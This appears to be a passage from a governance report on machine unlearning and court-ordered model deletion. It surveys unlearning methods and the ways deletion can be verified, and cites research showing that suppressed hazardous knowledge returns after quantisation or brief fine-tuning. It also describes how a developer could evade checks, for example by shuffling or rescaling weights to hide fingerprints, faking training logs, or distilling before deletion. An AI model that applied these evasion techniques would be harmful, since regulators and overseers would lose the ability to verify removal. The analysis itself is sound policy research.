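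Other methods alter the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes between reading a text and producing an answer. The best known is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). The developer picks a layer of the network and trains it so that texts on an unwanted subject, such as biological weapons, produce numbers pointing in a random direction, while the numbers for ordinary texts stay close to what they were. Later layers then receive nothing useful when the unwanted subject comes up.

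All these methods can easily make a model perform worse on the deleted data than if it had never been trained on it. Achille and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies photos as cats or dogs. After unlearning a photo of a dog, it should usually still classify that photo correctly, because a model trained without the photo would too. If it now labels the dog a cat, the developer has damaged the model instead of removing the photo's influence, and the strange answer may even draw attention to the photo. Similarly, gradient ascent can make a passage less likely than it would be for a model that had never been trained on it. The developer could find the right stopping point by comparing the model with one retrained without the passage, but a developer that had the retrained model could use it instead of unlearning.

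The retain set is meant to keep the model as capable as before, which is also a problem for a regulator that wants to take away a company's gain. If Ever users' photos made Everalbum's model better at recognising strangers, a model retrained without them would be somewhat worse at it. A company that tested the unlearned model on strangers' faces and adjusted it until the old accuracy came back would restore the benefit that Chopra wanted it to forfeit. Approximate unlearning is therefore better suited to removing memorised records than diffuse influence. Even with memorised records, Hutson and colleagues point to attacks that recovered supposedly removed data.

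### Output filters

A filter checks what users ask or what a model produces, and blocks or replaces certain answers. Developers sometimes call this unlearning, but filters like the one OpenAI described to the Italian authority do not change the model's weights. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the filter.

Filters, however, can block unwanted text that a model might still produce after unlearning. Achille and colleagues point out that even a perfectly unlearned model may produce text resembling the forget set, because a phrase can be the most likely answer to a question whether or not it was in the training data. A person who wants a chatbot to stop repeating a home address will not care how the model came to produce it. Hutson and colleagues therefore recommend using both, with exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests and filters for everyday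 safety. A filter does very little for a regulator concerned with what a company gained, because the company keeps using the same model for everything else.

### Models with removable parts

Since 2025, researchers have tried to build language models from which a developer can later remove data sources. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests building on SISA, so that the way a developer stores and trains on data would itself make unlearning verifiable.

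*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture of experts. In such a model, some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. The developer trains an ordinary model on public text. Each owner of private data receives a copy, adds a new expert, and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. The owner sends back the new weights but never the data, and the developer combines all the experts into one model. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router entry, and the model still works without further training.

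In a test with public text and three other sources, the combined model averaged 47.8 across a range of tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the sources separate therefore lowered the average score by about four points at most. In a larger version with seven sources, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

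This comes close to exact unlearning for a whole data source. It could satisfy even an order that covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, because the remaining experts never used that data. An optional final step makes the separation slightly less clean, because it adjusts all the router entries together on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. Skipping the step lowered the average score by only about one point, so a developer that wanted a clean separation could omit it.

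The guarantee covers a particular dataset, not the information in it. Shi and colleagues designed their sources not to overlap, but a news article may also appear in a Reddit post or on a public web page, and removing the news expert would leave the influence of those copies in place. The company would also have to destroy the expert after detaching it, because the expert could still reproduce some of its training data. Shi and colleagues prompted a model trained on mathematical documents with the openings of 10,000 of those documents, and it reproduced 1.6 per cent of them almost exactly. The public model, which was not trained on them, reproduced 0.1 per cent.

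In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) separate much smaller sources. Their model has a shared backbone and a pool of extra neurons called sinks, only a few of which are active for any one source. During training, information peculiar to a source tends to collect in its sinks, while what is common to many sources tends to collect in the backbone. To unlearn a source, the developer switches off its sinks. Ghosal and colleagues treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source, and the model still matched an ordinary one on standard tests.

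This design separates memorisation from diffuse influence almost by definition. Switching off the sinks should remove what was specific to an article, but the backbone also trained on that article and keeps whatever general skill the article supplied. Removing the article-specific material might be enough for a European regulator concerned about personal data in the weights. The FTC's usual wording would require the company to destroy the backbone as well.

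Shared weights cause a similar problem when developers merge separately trained models. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a way to subtract an expert from a merged model. It recommends leaving the removed expert's weights in the average of the shared weights only if perfect unlearning isn't necessary.

Developers can also use removable experts to isolate a subject instead of a source. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), the developer moves hazardous knowledge into certain experts, keeps the full model for authorised users and releases a version without those experts. The released version still needed a light round of RMU to match the strongest methods that alter weights directly, so removing the experts apparently didn't remove all the hazardous knowledge. A regulator could hardly accept this as compliance with a deletion order,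 because the company keeps the full model.

In all of these designs, the removable parts depend on shared weights. Every expert in FlexOlmo starts as a copy of the public model, which Shi and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens, mostly from the open web. If a court found that some of that text was unlawful, detaching experts wouldn't help. The developer would have to retrain the public model without it, and then every data owner would have to train a new expert.

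## Whether anyone can verify that a whole model is gone

A developer that retrains its model without the disputed data still has the old weights, so a regulator has to decide whether to believe the developer when it says it has destroyed them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how the law halts dangerous technologies, notes that the Everalbum and Rite Aid orders both rely on the company's own certification. Perez thinks destroying the model is more promising for AI than other legal approaches, because the danger lies in the weights and anything made from them. Verification is the central difficulty, because weights can be copied quickly and further training can disguise a derived model. Perez concludes that how well a deletion order works in practice depends on whether someone outside the company can check it.

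The statement that a model is gone combines four claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company erased this copy | An inspector watches the company destroy the drive, or runs a test that fills it with random data | The test covers only the storage it fills |
| No other copy exists | Inventories, records of downloads, testimony | Someone made a copy that no record shows |
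| No derived model survives | Comparison of the old model with a suspect one | Nobody knows which model to suspect, or the resemblance has faded |
| The company trained the replacement without the data | A log made during training, which a verifier partly reruns | The log is false or incomplete |

### Erasing one copy

Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and the old data stays there until something overwrites it. Computer scientists have developed a stronger method, called a proof of secure erasure, for removing malware from small connected devices such as sensors. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) surveys the main versions.

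The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device has to prove that it stored all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that holds all of it has no room for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as a moment during the exchange when the device's entire writable memory matches what the verifier sent.

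The device could cheat by sending each piece back as it arrives, without storing any of it. The earliest protocol, from 2010, prevents this by requiring a short checksum of the data instead. The key needed to compute the checksum is the last part of the random data, so the device can't start until everything has arrived and has to keep it all until then. If a hidden file takes up three tenths of the memory, the device has to discard three tenths of the random data and will almost certainly get the checksum wrong.

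Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. The protocols worked, although slow devices took several seconds. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than 300,000 times the memory of that largest microcontroller. The server that holds it may have 100 terabytes of storage, and sending that much random data over a fast 10-gigabit connection would take about 22 hours. This is practical for one machine, but the test overwrites everything, so the company would first have to move its lawful files elsewhere, and it could move the weights with them.

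Some protocols avoid the long transfer by sending a short seed from which the device calculates enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen parts of that data and requires quick answers. The guarantee may cover only some of the memory. In Gil-Pons and colleagues' example of an 8-kilobyte device, a cheating device has at most a one in 1,000 chance of passing, but the proof covers only 90 per cent of the memory. A tenth of the storage on a 100-terabyte server could hold about 70 copies of the model.

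A device can also cheat by getting help from another computer. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) notes that this trivially defeats the older protocols, which assume that the device can communicate only with the verifier. The paper's own protocols require only that the device's connection to any helper be relatively slow, so that outside help would delay its answers. A server in a data centre has fast connections to thousands of other machines, so it is a poor candidate for such a test unless an inspector disconnects it from them first.

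*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent for AI chips. The verifier places a large block of random data in a graphics processor's memory and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that requires reading the block in a scattered order. If the operator has moved the block to slower memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives late. The paper calls such measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs. Passing the test would show that the old model wasn't occupying that space at the time, but its weights could still be on a disk, because a graphics processor holds a model's weights only while someone is using them.

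Deletion is also hard to verify on solid-state drives, because their flash memory typically writes new data to a fresh block and leaves the old version in place for a while. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) considers reading every physical block the most reliable way to check a deletion, but too slow and expensive to recommend. The erasure protocols don't address this problem because they are designed to remove malware, not to prevent forensic recovery. For a model deletion order, shredding the drive in front of an inspector would often be simpler.

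### Looking for other copies

Someone can copy the 140 gigabytes to a portable drive, or send them over the same 10-gigabit connection in less than two minutes. Storing each weight in half a byte, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs, shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes. An erasure test on the company's server can't rule out a copy on a drive in someone's desk. The verifier would have to test every device that might hold a copy, and can't list them all. Evidence can make it seem less likely that another copy exists, but no technical test can show that none does.

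Evidence of deletion is much stronger if the developer restricted copying from the start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. They want to track every running copy of a model, but the same arrangement would help verify deletion. If a system limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, sending 140 gigabytes of weights would take almost 39 hours, while a page of text would still leave in a fraction of a second. An inspector could then look for long transfers and check who had physical access to the machines.

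A regulator can't create this evidence afterwards. By the time of an order, the company may have trained the model on ordinary servers, let engineers download checkpoints and delivered copies to customers. Security records might show some of those copies, but a company that never logged downloads can't prove that nobody downloaded a copy.

A hidden copy does the company little good unless somebody uses it. Once the company builds a product on the copy, outsiders can query the product, and a regulator may be able to demand its weights. The regulator can then compare those weights with the old model's, which could expose an exact copy and some derived models.

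### Recognising a derived model

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the random weights with which training begins. A layer of a neural network contains many hidden units, each with its own weights. Unit 5 in one model has no particular reason to resemble unit 5 in another, because their weights start out random. But if someone fine-tunes a copy of the first model, unit 5 in the copy will probably still resemble unit 5 in the original more than it resembles any other unit in the original.

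The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the paired units have the same position in both models. With only ten units, two unrelated models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million comparisons. Real layers have thousands of units, so even an imperfect match can be very strong evidence that the models share an origin.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 published models with the same design, and their tests identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models, Llemma, was further trained on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to hide where a model came from.

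An engineer can easily hide a model from the simpler tests by shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections. This changes the numbering those tests rely on but not the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of internal signals that an engineer would apparently have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. If the two matchings agree, the models are related. The test still recognised a relative of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced and retrained any one of its 32 main processing blocks (known as MLP layers). It has no proven false-alarm rate, but it behaved as a properly calibrated test should on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

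Other methods can mistake similar training data for common ancestry. For *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), researchers took two unrelated models and trained each further on children's stories and on computer code. Some existing methods mostly tracked how similar the new text was to the original training text. A regulator relying on them might accuse a company whose model had only learned from similar material, or clear a real descendant because someone had retrained it on code. The paper's own method identified the right descendant in both cases.

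*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern that makes it refuse harmful requests. The pattern survived fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models. After attacks designed to break the model's refusals, its similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, while unrelated model families scored near zero. The method could help identify copies of a chatbot, but a face recognition model like Everalbum's doesn't refuse requests, so it has no such pattern to check.

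#### Keeping a fingerprint before deletion

These comparisons require something from the old model, which a company destroys if it obeys the order. The regulator could keep a copy for later tests, but the copy could leak, and keeping it would seem to conflict with an order to destroy the model. Recording a fingerprint before the deletion would be safer.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, describe one that would take up almost no space. For each of seven weight matrices in a layer, it records a single number:

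fingerprint value = √(sum of the squared weights)

A model with 80 layers would have 560 such numbers, and nobody could run the model from them. To compare two models, one calculates how closely their numbers rise and fall together from layer to layer. Across more than 110 pairs, this comparison separated models with a common base from models of the same series and from unrelated ones. Telling closely related models apart required a more detailed comparison of the matrices, for which the regulator would have to keep much more data.

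A company that knew about the fingerprint could probably disguise it. In many language models, an engineer can multiply one matrix by ten and divide another by ten without changing the output. Using different factors in different layers would scramble the pattern. The fingerprint is therefore better suited to finding forgotten copies than deliberately hidden ones.

A regulator that can only query a suspect model could test it against the order of the old model's training data. Language models tend to memorize recent training text better than earlier text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether a suspect model, or the text it produces, still reflects the order in which another model was trained on its data. A regulator could keep a record of that order after the weights were gone. The developer might not have to reveal all its data,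 since the paper suggests using only a part, such as the order of Wikipedia articles. However, the tests require a great deal of text from the suspect model or retraining a collection of models.

#### Distilled models

A company could also distill its old model into a new one before deleting it. The new model can start from fresh random weights, so it shares no hidden units with the old one. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a model as independent. So even if their test finds that a replacement is independent, the replacement may still have been distilled from the old model.

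Developers have a commercial interest in detecting distillation, because competitors may copy their models this way. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They give both versions text written by a possible teacher and calculate:

score = earlier version's loss − suspect model's loss

A high score means the suspect has become much better at predicting that teacher's text. The researchers distilled 24 models, kept the 19 that had improved on their starting point, and tried to identify each one's teacher from four candidates. They succeeded almost every time, and in a separate experiment the signal appeared after only 32 training examples.

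A regulator would usually face a harder question, because it wouldn't know whether any distillation had taken place. When the researchers had calibrated the test on other models distilled from the same teachers, it gave the right yes-or-no answer 82.9 per cent of the time. With an unfamiliar teacher, accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A regulator could improve its chances by distilling test models from the old model before the company deleted it. Chen and Du (2026) took this approach in *Poster* and detected every distilled model at a 2 per cent significance level, but their study was preliminary and used a single teacher.

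For seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher from written reasoning, but never from final answers alone. They studied only models with one teacher, used in the last stage of training. A company trying to hide distillation could use several teachers or continue training afterwards.

Watermarks can make distillation easier to detect. A watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which a student model may pick up from its teacher's text. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that watermarks reliably carried over to distilled models. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark built into the model's weights that also carried over, although its detector wrongly flagged unmarked control models slightly more often than the intended 1 per cent of the time. Both methods protect a developer against copying by others. In a deletion case,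 however, the developer is the one suspected of copying the model, and it may never have added a watermark or could generate the distillation text without one.

### Checking how the company trained the replacement

Paravision swore that the products it was selling in 2022 used no data from Ever users. One way to test such a statement is membership inference, which examines the finished model for traces of particular photos. A training log would give a regulator more to examine.

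The best-known approach is proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them, along with settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for accepting a step:

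distance(recorded checkpoint, rerun checkpoint) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small tolerance. It has to be above zero because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

Rerunning every step would amount to training the model again, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, so the verifier checks a sample. *SciCheck* (2026) describes how to stop the developer from preparing only the steps it expects the verifier to check. The developer first publishes a hash of its checkpoints, a short code that would change if any of them were altered. The segments to rerun are then drawn at random, using a number that nobody could have known before the hash was published.

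Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns ten. If the company secretly used unlawful photos in 100 segments, the verifier has about a 65 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. If it used them in only one segment, the chance is 1 per cent, and rerunning 100 segments raises it only to 10 per cent. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a company that reuses a whole collection of photos, but give much weaker support to a claim that no photo was used at all, which the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would require.

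A dishonest developer may also fake the log. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found no proof that faking a log must take more computation than honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites attacks that produce false proofs with little computation. Some of these attacks fail if the developer has to commit to its data in advance, with timestamps, because it must then invent all the data before it knows which steps the verifier will check.

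*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shifted attention from the computation to the data. It defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. In the paper's own procedure, the developer commits to a random seed, which limits its ability to pick a convenient starting point. A model does unusually well for a time on examples it has just seen, so if a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data that the developer's training log lists for that stage, the log is probably false. This procedure caught all the attacks known from earlier work on proof-of-learning, though *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that the researchers tested the attacks individually, not in combination.

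The important question for a deletion order is whether the company used data it didn't list. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, argue that the memory test is poor at finding such data, because a model that has memorised all the listed data may also have been trained on other data. Their system creates a signed record at each training step, with hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. Each record depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove a step unnoticed. The system reruns about 1 per cent of the steps during training.

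Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It performs best when training is split between processors. In one such run, with about 2 billion weights and two graphics processors, it slowed training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. It detected added, removed or substituted data almost every time, at least in amounts large enough to change a model's behaviour in earlier experiments on corrupted data. A verifier can also search the record to check whether the developer used a particular example.

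This is the most promising evidence for a clean replacement, but it has limits. The faster version relies on software that runs on the developer's own machines and that the developer supposedly can't alter or imitate. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and they built the system to make published research more trustworthy, not to police a company with a valuable model to hide. The search also depends on matching data, and a photo's hash changes if someone crops it, so a company could list altered copies of the same faces that a simple search might miss.

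The record can help rule out some derived models, because the verifier knows the starting weights. If these came from a random seed chosen after the order, the new model can't be a fine-tuned version of the old one. Distillation would be harder to rule out, because someone would have to recognise the old model's outputs among the training data in the record.

Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the need for trust, because these cryptographic proofs show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) includes proofs that a particular record is not in a dataset. Speed is the main obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a 70-billion-weight model could take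 nearly two hours, and training requires many thousands of updates.

A company has to start any of these logs when training begins. A regulator could require one for a replacement model that the company hasn't built yet, but Paravision had released its new model before the FTC announced the settlement. Even a perfect log wouldn't prove that the company had deleted the old model, since it could train a clean replacement for inspectors and keep using the old weights elsewhere.

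### Inspectors, witnesses and customers

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for missing technology. They wrote mainly about treaties between governments that might cheat with great skill and resources, but say many of the same methods could apply to regulating companies. An ordinary company should be easier to inspect, because a regulator can demand its records and question its staff under national law.

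An independent assessor would be most useful before the deletion. The assessor could list the company's servers, backups and cloud accounts, then use the training logs to find which jobs read the disputed data and which files they produced. The assessor could then record fingerprints and sample outputs, watch the company destroy the files, and later examine the replacement model. This would provide good evidence about known copies and reasonable evidence about where the replacement came from. It would also correct a major weakness of sworn statements, that the company decides what to list.

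The assessor would still depend on records the company created. Logs from before the investigation are more credible than those written afterwards, and cloud providers' bills can reveal a server the company left out. But old logs may be incomplete for innocent reasons, and a small firm may never have kept any. An assessor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should at least approve the choice.

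Companies will object that training logs and weights are trade secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests using trusted third parties with a legal duty of secrecy. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing reruns in a data centre that both sides trust, although they think one would be hard to build. That is a serious obstacle between rival governments, but in a domestic case a court or regulator could more easily impose a secure site and punish leaks.

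Staff may know about copies that no log shows. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work for a wide range of claims. Suppose five engineers know that their employer kept a model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only one person knows. Whistleblowers are therefore a better safeguard against a company that builds a product on the old weights, which takes several people, than against one person who keeps a copy on a portable drive.

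Interviews can also correct honest mistakes. An engineer who copied a checkpoint to a personal computer may not remember doing so until someone asks about that model by name. For the same reason, the assessor should speak to former employees, and the order should protect those who come forward from retaliation.

For copies on customers' machines, a regulator could get the list of customers from contracts and invoices and write to them directly. Rite Aid itself had to send deletion instructions to the companies that had received its images. Customers have less reason than the developer to conceal the original wrongdoing, but they may want to keep software they have paid for. Their confirmation is only another certificate, so an assessor could visit the few largest customers and check a random sample of the rest.

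Perez thinks that an agency can develop the expertise to check deletion through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access and knowledge to check compliance. Courts have sometimes supervised companies for years, as in the antitrust case against Microsoft. In Epic Games' case against Apple, which Perez also discusses, a judge found Apple in contempt for undermining an order to allow links to outside payment options. App developers could see the fees and warning screens that Apple had added. But no outsider would see model weights kept on a private server, so a judge ordering deletion would need to appoint someone to look for them.

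Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to stop a dangerous AI system. The proposal concerns systems already running, but the same right would let an assessor examine storage and training logs without the company's consent. It would help little if the developer had already published the model's weights, as DeepSeek did, because nobody has a list of the people who downloaded them.

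## Whether unlearning removes what the data taught

A company that unlearns data instead of destroying its model keeps the weights, so it matters what they still contain. Researchers can study this more easily than regulators can, because they choose the training data and have full access to the model before and after unlearning. If the model is small, they can also train another one without the forget set, called the retrained reference, and compare it with the unlearned model.

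An unlearned model has to be compared with the reference because unlearning can remove too much as well as too little. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that some influence remains if the unlearned model still has an ability the reference lacks. They also argue that unlearning shouldn't remove an ability the reference has.

Researchers can question a model to measure how much of the forget set it recalls and how much it has lost of its other skills. But the model may hold information that doesn't appear in its answers. To look for this, they train the unlearned model a little further, or compress it, and check whether the missing material comes back faster than the reference model could have learned it.

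### The first contest and benchmarks

In 2023 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted an unlearning contest that somewhat resembled the Everalbum case. The organisers trained a model to estimate people's ages from photos of their faces, then supposed that some of those people had asked to withdraw their data. The 1,121 teams had to remove the influence of those people's photos in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

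To score the entries, the organisers retrained the model 512 times without the photos and ran each entry 512 times. For each forgotten photo, they looked for the rule that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones, based on each model's confidence in the correct answer. They turned the rule's error rate into an estimate of ε, the number that certified unlearning limits by proof. If the best rule is wrong 10 per cent of the time in each direction and δ is negligible, the estimate is:

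ε = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

If the best rule does no better than a coin toss, ε is zero. Unlike a proof, this kind of estimate can be too low, because a better rule might separate the models more accurately.

Several leading entries beat the published methods. The entry that scored best on forgetting discarded 99 per cent of the model's weights and lost the most marks for accuracy.

The retrained models were right about 85.6 per cent of the forgotten photos without having trained on them, because they had learned to judge age from other people's faces. A model that had only continued training on the remaining photos scored 93.6 per cent, so the forgotten photos still influenced it. Matching the retrained models' 85.6 per cent wasn't enough to show forgetting, because an average hides how a model performs on each photo. Some entries had similar average accuracy on the forgotten photos but very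 different scores for forgetting.

Triantafillou and colleagues warn that approximate unlearning is pointless if checking it takes more computing than retraining. A company could avoid this checking by relying on earlier tests of the same method, but only if the method works equally well on new data. Only some of the leading entries did well on a second dataset with little adjustment.

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is impractical, so Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, studied a smaller problem with invented data. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, fine-tuned a language model on all 4,000 pairs, and then tried to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference model took little compute to produce because it needed only the same fine-tuning without those authors. The test compares the probability the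 model assigns to a reworded correct answer with those it assigns to several wrong ones, which detects a model that avoids the original wording but still gives the correct answer a higher probability. None of the four unlearning methods they tried was effective.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that uses real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights. Most methods reduced the models' ability to recite the text or answer questions about it, though by varying amounts. Only one avoided serious privacy leakage, which occurs when a membership inference test can still tell that the forgotten text was in the training data. Unlearning too much can also cause leakage, because text that has become much harder to predict than unfamiliar text stands out.

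The methods often damaged the models' general abilities. They also worked poorly with repeated requests and with large forget sets, and the second weakness is especially relevant to model deletion orders. Lee, Huang and colleagues concluded that the methods weren't ready for practical use.

### Information that stays in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, looked for hidden knowledge using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for 785 facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Since the 628 facts gave no information about the other 157, a model that had really lost those 157 would have scored no better than chance on them.

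With all three unlearning methods, the model regained at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model achieved after the same retraining. Even when Deeb and Roger applied one method so forcefully that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, the model still regained most of the forgotten dates.

Unlearning worked better on facts the model had learned in a later round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, taught them to the model, and then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35 per cent of the original accuracy. A model that had never learned the birth years got up to 31.2 per cent right in the same test, so probably little information had survived.

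TOFU also uses facts added by fine-tuning, so its scores may overstate how well a method works on material from a model's main training. The finding is more encouraging for a company whose disputed data was added late in training, though going back to a checkpoint saved before then would still be safer. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. They also note that failing to recover facts doesn't prove the model has lost them, since another method might recover them.

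Unlearned material can return without any further training. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, quantised models that had unlearned the texts in MUSE. Before quantisation, models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other skills retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After each weight was stored in only four bits, they retained 83 per cent. In one case involving the Harry Potter books, retention rose from 13 to about 89 per cent.

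*QUAIL* (2026) explains this as a matter of rounding. Quantisation allows each weight only a limited number of values, separated by a fixed step:

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^bits

Suppose the weights range from −0.8 to 0.8. Rounding them to four bits gives a step of 1.6/16, or 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, both values round to 0.5, and the change disappears. With eight bits, the step is 0.00625, and the two values stay distinct.

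Unlearning tends to make changes this small because developers want to protect the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that the main benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 when Meta trained Llama 3 8B. Larger changes would survive the rounding but could harm unrelated abilities. The problem can arise without an attack, since a customer may quantise a model just to run it on a cheaper computer.

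It may be possible to prevent quantisation from restoring forgotten material. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests a newer method on the MUSE benchmark, with the model's weights quantised to four bits. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's score for reciting forgotten news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8 after quantisation, and its score for answering questions about them rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose for the Harry Potter books. These results are much better than the earlier ones, but they don't show that the method would also withstand retraining.

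Further training can also undermine other recent methods. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method meant to make a model forget everything outside a chosen subject. After the model was fine-tuned on just 400 examples from a general set of instructions, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that the harmful abilities were suppressed, not fully erased, and recommends the method only for models that nobody will train again. These methods are hard to rank because, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out, researchers have often tested them on different models and data, with different measures of success.

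### Distilling the unlearned model

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why unlearned material returns so easily. The researchers trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model until the two gave almost identical outputs, even for Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster.

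Two models can give the same answers to every question and still need different amounts of training to regain an ability. This weakens an easy assumption in legal arguments about perfect unlearning, that a model with the same outputs as the reference model must also have the same contents.

The researchers also trained a third model to imitate the reference, this time starting from random weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. Its initial weights contained no knowledge of Korean, and training on the reference's outputs didn't add any.

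A company that needs unlearning has no reference model to imitate. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a new model with random weights. The new model relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned one, and with some unlearning methods it came close to the reference model. They got similar results for a model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, although one unlearning method worked less well in this case.

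Distilling into a new model costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

If α is zero, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the old weights are gone and the model starts afresh. Values of α in between require less computing, but the model regains forgotten abilities more easily. At the strongest setting tested, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

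These models had about 100 million weights. The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. The method made relearning harder but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent on average. They suspect they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model was originally trained on.

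Distillation also lets a developer leave out memorised records. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that one distilled model had memorised 706 training examples. The researchers removed those examples from the distillation data and repeated the process. Although the teacher had trained on all the examples, the new model memorised only four, none of them among the original 706.

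Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe how a student model that shares its teacher's base weights can inherit the teacher's behavioural traits, even from text unrelated to those traits. The work concerns traits such as a preference for a certain animal, so it doesn't show that training records are passed on in the same way. It does suggest that starting the student from random weights is safer than starting it from a partly damaged copy.

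### Leaving the data out from the start

The strongest evidence that removal can work comes from models that never trained on the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed between 8 and 10 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, which was more than ten times as much further training as models given safeguards after training could resist.

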